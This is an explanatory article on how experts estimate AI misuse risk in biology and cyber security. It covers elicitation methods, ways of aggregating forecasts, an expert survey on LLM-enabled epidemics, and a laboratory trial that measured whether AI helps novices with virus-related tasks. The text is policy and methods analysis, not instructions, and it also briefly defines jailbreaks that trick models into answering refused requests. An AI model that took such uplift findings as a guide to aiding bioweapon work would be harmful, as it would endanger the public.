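# How experts assess the risk that AI is misused, and how they compare it across biology, cyber security and other fields

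## What experts are asked to judge and how their judgements are collected

Misuse risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the probability and severity of harm that people deliberately cause with the help of AI. A criminal might use a model to write malicious software, and a terrorist might ask one for help making a weapon. Most of the concern is about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time, and especially large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. The most commonly discussed fields are cyber attacks and biological weapons. Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons are also discussed, and these three and biological weapons are together called CBRN.

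Governments, AI developers and researchers want to know how large the risk of AI misuse is because it affects which models should be released and with what safeguards. No one can measure this risk directly because, as Lorenz and Fritz point out in *Scalable Delphi* (2026), nobody can run controlled experiments on real adversaries. Instead, they usually use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting estimates, mostly probabilities, from people who know the subject. The nuclear industry has relied on expert panels for decades, but their use for AI is recent.

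### Capability, uplift and risk

An expert on such a panel may have to judge capability, uplift or risk. Capability is what a model can do, such as how many questions about laboratory work it answers correctly. Uplift is how much more a malicious actor can do with the model than with other available tools, such as a search engine or a textbook. Risk also depends on how many people try, how often they succeed and how much damage each success does. A very capable model can give little uplift if a textbook would have worked as well or if the user lacks the practical skill to carry out the model's advice.

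*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support. The word is also ambiguous, since safety researchers use it to mean a gain in ability that may create danger, while researchers who study human performance use it to mean any gain in output from access to AI.

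AI developers' safety policies mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, object that capability is only the source of risk, and that these thresholds leave out how attackers behave, whom they target and how the harm comes about. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, asks how much more likely a major epidemic would be if an AI system enabled 10% more science graduates to make a virus in the laboratory. A study that found such an increase would not be enough to answer that question.

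A simple formula connects the pieces:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

In a hypothetical case, criminals attempt a type of fraud 100,000 times a year. One attempt in ten succeeds, and each success costs the victim $50,000, so the expected harm is 100,000 × 0.10 × $50,000, or $500 million a year. An AI model then raises the success rate from 10% to 11%. In a second hypothetical case, for comparison, someone attempts an act of sabotage once in fifty years, and the model makes success ten times as likely.

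| | Attempts per year | Harm per success | Success without AI | Success with AI | Added expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 100,000 | $50,000 | 10% | 11% | $50 million |
| Sabotage | 0.02 | $100 million | 1% | 10% | $180,000 |

The small uplift adds nearly 300 times as much expected harm as the large one. But this ranking depends on severity. If a successful act of sabotage cost $1 trillion instead of $100 million, the same tenfold uplift would add $1.8 billion a year, far more than the added harm from fraud. Much of the argument about whether biology or cyber security deserves more worry also depends on how severe a successful attack is assumed to be.

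Murray and colleagues use the same three factors but split the number of attempts into the number of actors and the attempts each one makes. AI can affect every factor. It may draw in people who would not otherwise have tried, speed up those already active, improve their odds or increase the damage. Murray and colleagues also break the probability of success into steps, and because an attacker must complete all of them, modest gains at each step compound. An attack with five steps, each with a 50% chance of success, succeeds about 3% of the time. If the chance at each step rises to 60%, the attack succeeds about 8% of the time.

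The formula multiplies averages, which is accurate only if the factors do not vary together. They probably do, since an attack that becomes easier should attract more attackers, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their models leave this link out. The formula also simplifies harm to a single average. Expected harm is the sum of each outcome's probability multiplied by its severity, so a rare, enormous outcome can dominate the total. Murray and colleagues expect their method to understate the risk in such cases and would model the extremes separately.

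### The evidence in front of the experts

The most common evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks on which researchers score AI models. Benchmarks are cheap to run and let researchers compare models, but they stop being useful once the best models score near the maximum. Even a good benchmark covers narrow tasks without a human user, so it measures capability, and experts have to guess the uplift. In a red-team exercise, specialists try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model. If they succeed, the model can produce that behaviour. Failure is weaker evidence, because the specialists may not have tried hard enough.

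An uplift trial compares how people with and without an AI model perform on the same task, so it comes closest to measuring uplift directly. Such trials are slow, and their participants are rarely the people experts worry about. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) assumes that most will recruit college students, who tend to be motivated and somewhat familiar with AI. It expects ethical review, experiments and interpretation to take weeks to months, by which time a newer model may be out. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) adds that no one can stage a realistic trial of the most capable state hackers attacking espionage targets, and that trials can test only systems that already exist.

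Incident records document real harm in which AI played a part, which no test can do. Murray and colleagues judge that there are still too few incidents for statistical analysis. An incident with last year's model may also reveal little about this year's. Historical attack rates provide the baseline, which is the level of success or risk without the AI help being assessed, but they cannot show how AI will change it. Intelligence from state agencies or security firms can reveal who intends an attack and what they have already tried, but outsiders can seldom check it, and it misses groups that nobody is watching.

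None of these leads to a yearly probability without somebody's judgement in between.

### From a panel to a set of estimates

The best-known way of collecting expert judgement is the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed in the 1950s. Lorenz and Fritz describe how it usually works. Experts receive a briefing on the problem and the evidence, then make their estimates alone and write down their reasons. A facilitator removes the names, summarises the estimates and the arguments, including those behind the outliers, and sends the summary to the experts. They revise their estimates, and the cycle repeats until the estimates settle or the planned rounds are complete. Three rounds typically take three to four months, and new AI models come out more often than that.

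The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate) is a modified Delphi in which experts give private estimates, hold a discussion, and then give a second round of private estimates. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues described it for conservation scientists in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* (2018), and Murray and colleagues adopted it for AI risk.

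Organisers start by choosing a panel. Hemming and colleagues report that age, experience and publications are poor guides to who will estimate well. The best guide is past performance on closely related questions, but organisers rarely have that information. Hemming and colleagues therefore advise recruiting ten to twenty people of varied background, although a panel gains little accuracy beyond six to twelve. Recruiting is harder still for AI misuse, because few people know both AI and a field such as virology. Some studies add superforecasters. These generalists lack the specialists' laboratory experience, but they have a strong measured record in forecasting tournaments, which the specialists don't have.

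Questions need precise wording because experts can interpret a phrase like "a serious biological attack soon" differently. The Forecasting Research Institute's study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* instead asked for the risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. It then asked how that risk would change if LLMs reached specified capabilities. Answers to the second question are conditional forecasts, which are probabilities that assume a stated event has happened.

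The difference between two conditional forecasts may not reflect the effect of the condition. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Reciprocal Scoring* with an example from the COVID-19 pandemic. A forecaster may believe that mask mandates save lives and still predict more deaths with a mandate than without, because governments impose mandates when the pandemic is going badly. Conditional questions about AI have the same flaw. An expert who imagines that models have passed some test by 2027 may also imagine that biotechnology in general has moved faster, and raise their estimate of the risk for that reason. Karger and colleagues propose asking forecasters to assume that the change takes effect at once and everything else stays as it is.

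Under the IDEA protocol, experts estimate a quantity by giving its lowest plausible value, its highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two limits. They give the limits first so that the best guess doesn't anchor them. For the probability of a single event, the protocol omits the confidence question because people struggle to judge how likely their own probability estimate is to be right. The analyst then converts the intervals to a common confidence level. For example, if an expert's best guess is 20 attacks a year, with limits of 10 and 40 and 50% confidence, the analyst gets an 80% interval by multiplying the distance from the best guess to each limit by 80/50, which gives 4 to 52.

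Researchers disagree about how much experts should know before they give a number. Hemming and colleagues prefer to hold back background data until the discussion, because people anchor on figures they see, even irrelevant ones. Murray and colleagues provide base rates, incident reports and similar past cases along with the questions. Sharing data early may pull the whole panel towards one figure, but withholding it leaves some members guessing about facts that others know.

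In the discussion, the experts see one another's estimates under code names and question the reasoning. The purpose is to expose misread questions and share evidence, and the experts need not agree at the end. Everyone then estimates again in private. Hemming and colleagues describe a panel that estimated the density of a coral-eating starfish on a reef. All but one member put it at 0.50 or lower, but the remaining estimate was so high that the group's average was 10.16. After the discussion, three people revised their estimates and the average fell to 0.32, much closer to the true value, which was later found to be 0.14.

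### Why the average can be ten times the median

The starfish panel could correct its outlier, but a panel on catastrophic risk often cannot, because nobody knows whether the outlier is wrong. Suppose five experts give the yearly probability of some disaster as 0.03%, 0.07%, 0.1%, 0.3% and 4.5%. The median, or middle answer, is 0.1%, while the mean is 1.0%, and nine tenths of that mean comes from one expert. Both numbers are correct summaries, and a newspaper could report either.

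*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014) explains that random error tends to push the mean of a set of probabilities towards 50%, because probabilities cannot go below 0% or above 100%, and that the median does not have this problem. For example, someone whose considered view is 0.1% can give an answer that is several percentage points too high, but at most 0.1 percentage points too low.

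A third option is to convert the probabilities into odds and take the geometric mean, which for the five experts above gives about 0.2%. On geopolitical questions, where the outcomes eventually become known, this method has tended to predict better than a plain average. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues against it with a simpler case, in which one expert says 1%, another says 10%, and you have no idea whom to trust. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 3.2%, and the plain average gives 5.5%. If you think that one of the two experts is right, and that each is equally likely to be right, the laws of probability give 5.5%.

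The choice should depend on why the high answer is high. The median protects against a slip or a misreading, but it also discards the answer of an expert who knows something the other four don't. That loss is serious when estimating expected harm, because large outcomes account for most of it. Readers are best served by seeing the full spread of answers, and Hemming and colleagues also advise publishing the individual second-round estimates beside the group figure.

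### Scoring forecasts of events that may never happen

Ordinary forecasts can be checked against what happens. A good forecaster is calibrated, which means that the stated probabilities match how often the events occur. *A self-governing, self-regulating system for assessing scientific predictive power* (2022) gives the example of rain, which over a long period should fall on about 20% of the days for which the forecast gave a 20% chance. The Brier score for each forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The Brier score is a "proper" scoring rule, which means that forecasters expect their best score when they state what they really believe.

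Scoring forecasts against outcomes cannot reliably distinguish good forecasts from bad ones when the events are rare. If one expert puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% and another at 1%, their Brier scores after a year without one are 0.000001 and 0.0001, both nearly perfect. Even a century without a catastrophe would not settle which expert is right, since the chance of such a century is 90% under the first forecast and 37% under the second.

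Reciprocal scoring is meant to get round this. Karger, Monrad and colleagues divide forecasters with strong records into two separate groups and ask each person to predict the other group's median forecast, with larger prizes for closer predictions. If forecasters expect the other group to research the question seriously, their best prediction of its median is their own best estimate of the true answer.

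Forecasters who are rewarded for matching each other can also win without making an effort. In an example from Karger and colleagues, three forecasters must predict how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. If all three write zero, they all match and collect the prize, and none would gain by changing their answer. This no longer holds if it is common knowledge that at least one of them always does the work. A forecaster may also withhold private information because they expect the other group not to have it. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams, so that someone in the other group probably has the same information.

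They tested reciprocal scoring in a randomised experiment on questions with known answers. Forecasters scored this way were as accurate as those under a proper scoring rule, and both groups did better than a control group. However, *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such methods, notes that the experiment resembled a related technique more than reciprocal scoring itself, and that skilled forecasters may be better at colluding. Reciprocal scoring also rewards agreement, so no prize can correct a mistake that a whole profession shares. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock therefore present it in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* as a supplement to ordinary scoring.

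The other approach is to ask experts a related question whose answer will become known. Hemming and colleagues recommend test questions for this purpose. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, compares forecasts with the result of a laboratory trial. Accurate forecasts on such a question are evidence of skill at predicting trials, but whether that skill extends to predicting terrorist attacks remains untested.

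### Many attacks in one field, almost none in the other

All this matters to different degrees in cyber security and biology. Cyber attacks happen every day and leave data behind. According to Murray and colleagues, Rodriguez and colleagues drew on more than 12,000 real incidents to analyse how AI helps attackers. An expert who predicts that AI will multiply the damage tenfold can be proved wrong within a year or two if the damage stays flat. It is harder to tell whether AI caused a rise in attacks, because models and attacks are changing at the same time and one change need not have caused the other.

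Mass-casualty biological attacks almost never happen. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (2026) reports that the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, remain the deadliest biological attack in modern American history, although American universities produce nearly 10,000 PhDs in the biological and biomedical sciences every year. The record is too sparse to show whether attacks are rare because very few people with the skill want to use it or because those who want to attack lack the skill. An AI model that spreads the skill could change the risk a great deal if lack of skill is the obstacle, but much less if lack of intent is.

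Fifty years without a particular kind of attack would be reasonably strong evidence that its yearly probability had been below about 6%. Experts who put the probability at 0.1% and experts who put it at 1% could both accept this limit and still disagree.

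## A survey of biologists and forecasters on the risk of a human-caused epidemic

Experts disagreed widely about the risk of biological attack long before chatbots existed. In 2005 the American senator Richard Lugar published a poll of 85 specialists in national security and the spread of weapons. Their median estimate of the chance of a major biological terrorist attack with "numerous fatalities" was 10% within five years and 20% within ten. Individual answers for the ten-year period ranged from 0% to 100%.

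Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, re-examined the poll and noted that no such attack had happened since. Anyone who answered 100% was wrong, but the median may have been right, because an event with a 20% chance fails to happen four times out of five. The way Lugar ran the poll is a better reason to doubt it. He and his staff chose people they knew, and they wanted to draw attention to the spread of weapons. Lugar himself warned that the poll was not scientific, but most documents that cite it ignore the warning. Some respondents also seem to have answered carelessly, since the median estimate for a chemical attack was 15% over both five and ten years.

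Boddie, Watson and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat*, used a more careful method, a Delphi study, but their participants agreed no more closely. The 59 participants, from biology, medicine, public health, national security and international affairs, estimated the chance that a biological weapon would affect at least 100 people within ten years. Their estimates ranged from 1% to 100%, with an average of 57.5%, and people with a background in biology tended to give lower ones. If the risk is the same each year, that average is equivalent to about 8% a year, while Lugar's median is equivalent to about 2%. The two figures are for different events, though, since an attack can affect 100 people without killing many of them.

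### Forecasts without written reasons

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts about catastrophes and tried to persuade one another. The experts included 14 specialists in biological risk. Williams compares the specialists' answers with the superforecasters' in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* The median superforecaster gave a 0.01% chance that an engineered pathogen would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median biorisk expert gave 1%.

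A hundredfold gap like this carries over into any calculation that relies on the estimates. For example, *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses a yearly extinction risk of 0.0002% in a scenario based on the superforecasters' forecasts and 0.0228% in one based on the experts' forecasts.

But the experts predicted fewer large biological attacks than the superforecasters did. Asked how many times biological weapons would kill more than 100,000 people by 2050, the experts gave a median of zero, both for attacks by states and for attacks by anyone else. The superforecasters' medians were 0.15 and 0.038. It is odd that the experts put extinction at 1% but expected no attack even of this size. Williams suggests that forecasters may not have connected their overall estimates with the specific ways a disaster could happen, or that the experts were thinking of other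 ways, such as an AI releasing a pathogen by itself. The experts may also have expected the danger to come after 2050. And most of the biological questions were optional, so different experts may have answered them.

Participants worked in teams on most questions and wrote down their reasons. Many expected technology to make dangerous pathogens easier to create, but they disagreed about how hard it is to make one that is both deadly and contagious enough, and about whether anyone would want to use it. Sceptics argued that nobody can aim a pathogen at a chosen target, and that states and terrorists have simpler ways to kill people. Others replied that a state without nuclear weapons might want such a pathogen as a deterrent, and that a group hoping to kill everyone would not mind that it spreads.

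This exchange did not cover the questions about extinction or about catastrophes that kill at least a tenth of humanity, because the organisers feared that written arguments would spread dangerous information. Participants answered these questions in separate surveys before and after the tournament and gave no reasons. The precaution was sensible, but it made the answers much less useful, because nobody can tell whether an expert's 1% rests on a detailed scenario that would have convinced the superforecasters or on a mistake that they would have spotted. Between the two surveys, the superforecasters' median estimate for extinction from an engineered pathogen fell about tenfold and the experts' rose slightly. Only 7 of the 14 biorisk experts completed the final survey, so the rise may just reflect who dropped out.

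The groups were closer on a question that they could discuss, about an engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of the population within five years. The medians were 4% for superforecasters and 10.25% for biorisk experts. Discussion may not explain this, because people may also find it easier to agree about less extreme events. Open discussion is difficult in any survey on biological misuse, because the most specific reasons, which would be the most useful to other experts, could also be the most useful to an attacker.

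People's estimates of very small probabilities also depend on how the question is asked. In the discussion under *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, a reader suggested that people who answer in percentages anchor on the range from 1 to 99. An employee of the institute replied that the size of this effect in a survey of the public had surprised the organisers. The employee thought it had probably affected the tournament's participants less, because most of the experts already held considered views.

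### Sixty-eight people and thirteen scenarios

After the tournament, Williams suggested that later surveys might be more useful if they asked for estimates under stated conditions, because an overall estimate depends on what each forecaster assumes about future policy. She then led a study that did this for AI, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, according to TIME, which saw the results before publication. There was little evidence at that time. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a review from December 2024, found that studies of the subject were at an early stage and often speculative.

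The Forecasting Research Institute recruited experts from leading molecular biology laboratories, the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think tanks. Of the 46 experts, 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 11 in biosecurity alone and 8 in laboratory biology alone. More than three quarters had a doctorate. The institute invited the superforecasters based on their results in geopolitical tournaments. People who go to workshops on AI and biosecurity probably worry more about the subject than the average biologist does, so a different mix of experts could have produced a different median.

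All participants estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. This wording includes epidemics that don't involve AI and those caused by laboratory accidents rather than attacks. The participants then re-estimated the probability under thirteen scenarios about what LLMs could do, and under further scenarios that added safeguards.

| What the experts assumed | Median estimate for 2028 |
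|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a written test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a living virus | 1.25% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a living virus, and safeguards are in place | 0.4% |

The experts' estimates were also close to 1.5% for several other capabilities, and the superforecasters gave similar answers. A rise from 0.3% to 1.5% means at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year, a loss that other studies express in money.

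The 0.3% is not the risk in a world without AI, although Williams and colleagues call it a baseline. It is an overall forecast, which already includes whatever chance the expert gave to dangerous AI capabilities arriving in time. The laws of probability connect it to the conditional forecasts:

overall risk = (chance the condition is met × risk if it is met) + (chance it is not met × risk if it is not met)

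An expert who held both median views would put the risk at 0.3% overall and at 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. If this expert gave a match a 10% chance, the implied risk without one would be about 0.17%. The expert could not consistently give a match more than a 20% chance, because 20% of 1.5% already makes up the whole 0.3%.

The fivefold increase between the medians may also differ from the increase that a typical expert expected. Suppose three experts start with estimates of 0.1%, 0.3% and 2%, and raise them to 1.5%, 0.4% and 2.2% after hearing of the match. The group's median rises fivefold, from 0.3% to 1.5%, but the first expert's estimate rises fifteenfold and the other two change very little.

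The institute's charts show a 95% confidence interval around each median. This interval indicates how far the median might move if the institute had surveyed a different sample of similar experts. It narrows as a panel grows, even if the members still disagree by a factor of a thousand, so a short bar does not mean the experts agree. TIME reported the medians as the views of "the average expert", which could also mislead readers because a panel's average can be far from its median.

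The last row of the table assumes two sets of safeguards. AI companies would keep their most capable models proprietary and protect them against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering requests it should refuse. Major economies would also require companies that make synthetic DNA and similar material to screen their customers and orders, which the law did not require in 2025, according to TIME. Together these measures removed 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that the AI capability had added to the estimated risk. The institute recruited the experts for their knowledge of biology and biosecurity, so their judgement about screening deserves more weight than their judgement about jailbreaks. The 0.4% also applies to the scenario in which AI helps non-experts make a virus, so it does not show how well the same safeguards would work for a model that matches virologists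 on a written test.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The written test in the survey is the Virology Capabilities Test, designed by SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics. It has 279 questions about laboratory methods and working out why an experiment has failed. Virologists developed and reviewed the questions, and the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Of the questions, 172 require images. Experts got 21.1% of the other 107 right, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of testing its own model. Anthropic points out that the experts answered questions within their own speciality, so the questions are evidently hard even for people who know the subject.

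The survey's condition was that a model match the best of five teams of virologists, which is harder than beating an individual virologist. OpenAI's o3 met it in April 2025, when the institute and SecureBio compared the model with the teams. Other developers' models soon did well on the test too. NTI, which works on nuclear and biological threats, reports that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all outperform human experts on it.

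Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, who co-wrote the survey, told TIME that safety experts have long thought terrorist groups struggle to make biological weapons partly because they lack the expertise to fix laboratory work that goes wrong. If a chatbot can supply that expertise, he said, many more people could have it.

But the test measures only the advice. In each question, an expert has already described the problem clearly. A novice in a real laboratory would have to notice that something had gone wrong, describe it accurately, and then carry out the advice by hand, which takes tacit knowledge. The test also does not cover how someone would obtain materials or avoid the police. Anthropic's models have improved steadily on the test, but the company acknowledges that a quiz is not enough to judge what AI contributes to biological risk.

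### Wrong about when, but perhaps not about what follows

Most participants thought AI would not match the top team until after 2030, but it did so within months of the survey. The institute thinks AI had probably also met another of the conditions by then, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats. On this evidence, the experts and superforecasters were poor judges of how fast AI was improving.

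The experts may still have judged the consequences well. A virologist may not know when a chatbot will be able to diagnose a failed experiment, but still know how often such failures stop a beginner. The two judgements require different knowledge, and the institute chose its experts for their knowledge of biology and biosecurity.

The error about timing is still a reason for some caution about the 1.5% estimate. People who expected the match in the 2030s may have estimated the risk with that decade's AI in mind, including abilities that o3 did not have. Their 1.5% would then apply to a more capable model than the one that passed the test.

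It took only a few months to check the forecast about timing, but a 2028 without a human-caused epidemic would hardly help to decide whether the risk was 0.3% or 1.5%. Righetti notes that even experts who use similar models have reached vastly different conclusions, for example about nuclear terrorism and laboratory accidents.

### Whether the risk is now 1.5%

TIME reported in a headline that today's AI could make pandemics five times more likely. The claim is based on the experts' estimate that the risk would rise fivefold if AI matched the virologists, which it has done. Josh Rosenberg, who heads the institute, was more cautious, telling TIME that AI capabilities expected soon "could meaningfully increase" the risk. The experts were also forecasting for 2028, not 2025, and an epidemic that kills 100,000 people is not necessarily a pandemic.

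A more basic problem is that conditional forecasts, like those about mask mandates, do not isolate the effect of the condition. Imagine a forecaster who believes that help with virology has no effect on the risk. She thinks there is a 10% chance that AI in general is advancing fast, in which case the risk in 2028 is 1.6% because of what other AI tools will be able to do. If AI is advancing slowly, she thinks the risk is 0.16%. She also thinks that AI is 90% likely to match the virologists by early 2026 if progress is fast and 1% likely if it is slow.

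Her overall forecast for 2028 is 0.3%. If she learns that AI has matched the virologists, she becomes about 91% sure that progress is fast, and her forecast rises to 1.5%. Both forecasts match the survey's medians, even though she doesn't believe that a chatbot's virology advice will cause any epidemics.

She would be right to raise her forecast, because the match is evidence of fast progress. But her answers don't show that virology advice causes the extra risk, or that the risk would return to 0.3% if models stopped giving it. The survey offers slight evidence that some experts reasoned as she did. Enabling half of all non-experts to make a living virus is far closer to a real attack than doing well on a written test, yet the median was 1.25% for the virus and 1.5% for the test. The difference is small enough to be chance, but if the experts had considered only what each capability would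 cause, the figure for the virus should have been clearly higher.

Even as a prediction, the 1.5% does not apply directly to the world after April 2025, because the survey's condition concerned the first quarter of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute has described that condition in two ways. In its summary memo, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, AI must achieve the result in that quarter. In its online post, someone must perform the evaluation in that quarter, so AI could have had the ability for some time. AI in fact matched the virologists about a year earlier, which leaves more time before 2028 for the capability to spread and for people to build defences.

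The result may have come early because AI advanced faster than the experts expected, or because the test was easier for language models than they expected. Only the first explanation would justify a higher estimate of the risk. An expert who answered 1.5% may have pictured a model that could guide a beginner through months of laboratory work, and o3's score does not show that it could do that.

A conditional forecast also applies only if the forecaster has learned that the condition is met and nothing else relevant. Experts have learned a good deal since early 2025, so they are worth asking again. TIME reported that the institute planned to survey the same experts to see whether their estimates had risen as they said they would. In a later survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates for 2028 after seeing the results of a laboratory trial.

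## A laboratory trial that tested what experts had predicted

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested whether AI helps novices with the laboratory work involved in making a virus. Before the result came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict it.

Earlier experiments had mostly tested plans on paper. In January 2024 RAND found no statistically significant difference between the attack plans of teams with a language model and those of teams with only the internet, meaning that chance could easily explain the gap. In the same month OpenAI gave 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students written questions about making a biological threat. Access to GPT-4 raised the biologists' accuracy by 0.88 points out of ten and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. *Measuring skill-based uplift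 from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot that put beginners in a laboratory, but the pilot was too small to give a significant result.

### 153 novices and five tasks

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports Active Site's trial. It defines a novice as someone with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects, so they were not a random sample of the public. Active Site paid them by the hour, with a bonus for finishing.

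Everyone took a four-hour course on using LLMs. Active Site then randomly assigned 77 people to a group with AI and the internet, and 76 to a group with the internet only. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3, which had matched the top virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. These models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. For the other group, Active Site blocked AI tools on the devices and the network.

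The participants worked for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They began with a warm-up task in handling small volumes of liquid. They then had three core tasks: keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus. The final task was measuring genetic material. The virus is safe to work with because it cannot reproduce by itself, and it is easier to make than some viruses that cause disease.

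Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to find a method, work out how to use the equipment, and choose materials from a list that included some they didn't need. They could try each task as often as they liked. The scientists who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from. Before the trial began, Active Site registered its main outcome, the share of people who completed all three core tasks, so it could not later pick the measure with the most striking result.

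### Four successes against five

Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed the core tasks. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also gives the success rates for each task.

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Keeping cells alive (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
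| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Nine successes are too few to show whether AI helped, hindered or made no difference. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded and one fewer in the internet group, the rates would have been 7.8% and 5.3%, and AI would have appeared to raise success by nearly half.

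If AI really doubled the success rate from 5% to 10%, a trial of this size would still find no more successes in the AI group than in the other about one time in seven. Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. After consulting experts and running pilots, they had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At those rates, 150 people would have been enough to detect the difference.

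The trial is much better evidence against a very large effect. If 40% of novices with AI could do the work, about 31 of the 77 should have succeeded.

Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimate that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Given the model and the data, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies in that range, and an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. They devised this analysis after the trial, when they knew that the main comparison had too few successes. Such post-hoc analyses deserve less weight than registered ones because researchers have more freedom in how to run them.

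The model's direct estimate of the gain on the three core tasks together was 1.32 times, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. That is less than the gain of almost three times that would result if the tasks were independent and each had a gain of 1.42 times. The AI group did slightly worse on one of the three tasks, assembling DNA.

Some of the detailed results also favour the AI group. On average, it reached the required standard for keeping cells alive about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of them a larger share of the AI group had completed the step. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, so the steps are not 22 separate tests. But AI may have helped people start work that they could not finish in eight weeks, and a real attacker might have longer.

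### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

One possible reason the models helped so little, despite doing so well on written tests, is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which a chatbot can't easily put into words. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what to do with the hands. Over the eight weeks, people who had AI came to see it as less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

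Participants may also have used the models badly. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a photograph, although the models could have checked one for signs of what had gone wrong. But people who used AI more, or uploaded more images, were not significantly more likely to keep their cells alive, so more use alone would probably not have changed the results much.

The models also often produced answers that "looked plausible but were wrong", Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times in *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. An expert might have noticed the errors, but a novice had little to check the answers against. Participants with AI asked for their first materials sooner than the others, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

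Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), examined the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks for the DNA task. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having requested the right ones, but only 12 finished the task. Many of the 56 had requested several options and then used the wrong ones, so a lack of practical skill explains fewer of the failures than the original count suggested. Only 29 people made their last attempt with materials and a method that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded.

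The other 31 might have failed in the lab anyway, and those who chose well may have been more capable to begin with. Even so, the reanalysis shows that part of the difficulty lay in choices people make at a computer, where a better model could help. Rodriguez and colleagues say that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. If they are right, the same trial with newer models could find more uplift, though better advice will make less difference if practical skill is the main obstacle.

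### The specialists' predictions

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of each group in the trial would complete all three core tasks.

| Median prediction | Internet only | AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Biosecurity experts | between 8% and 30% | between 16% and 40% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
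| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

With a 27% success rate, about 21 people in the AI group would have succeeded instead of four. Every group's median forecast was too high, but the virologists, who knew the work best, were furthest off. They expected nearly a third of novices to succeed without AI. People who have done a procedure for years may underestimate how hard it is for a beginner, although more novices kept their cells alive than Hong and colleagues had expected.

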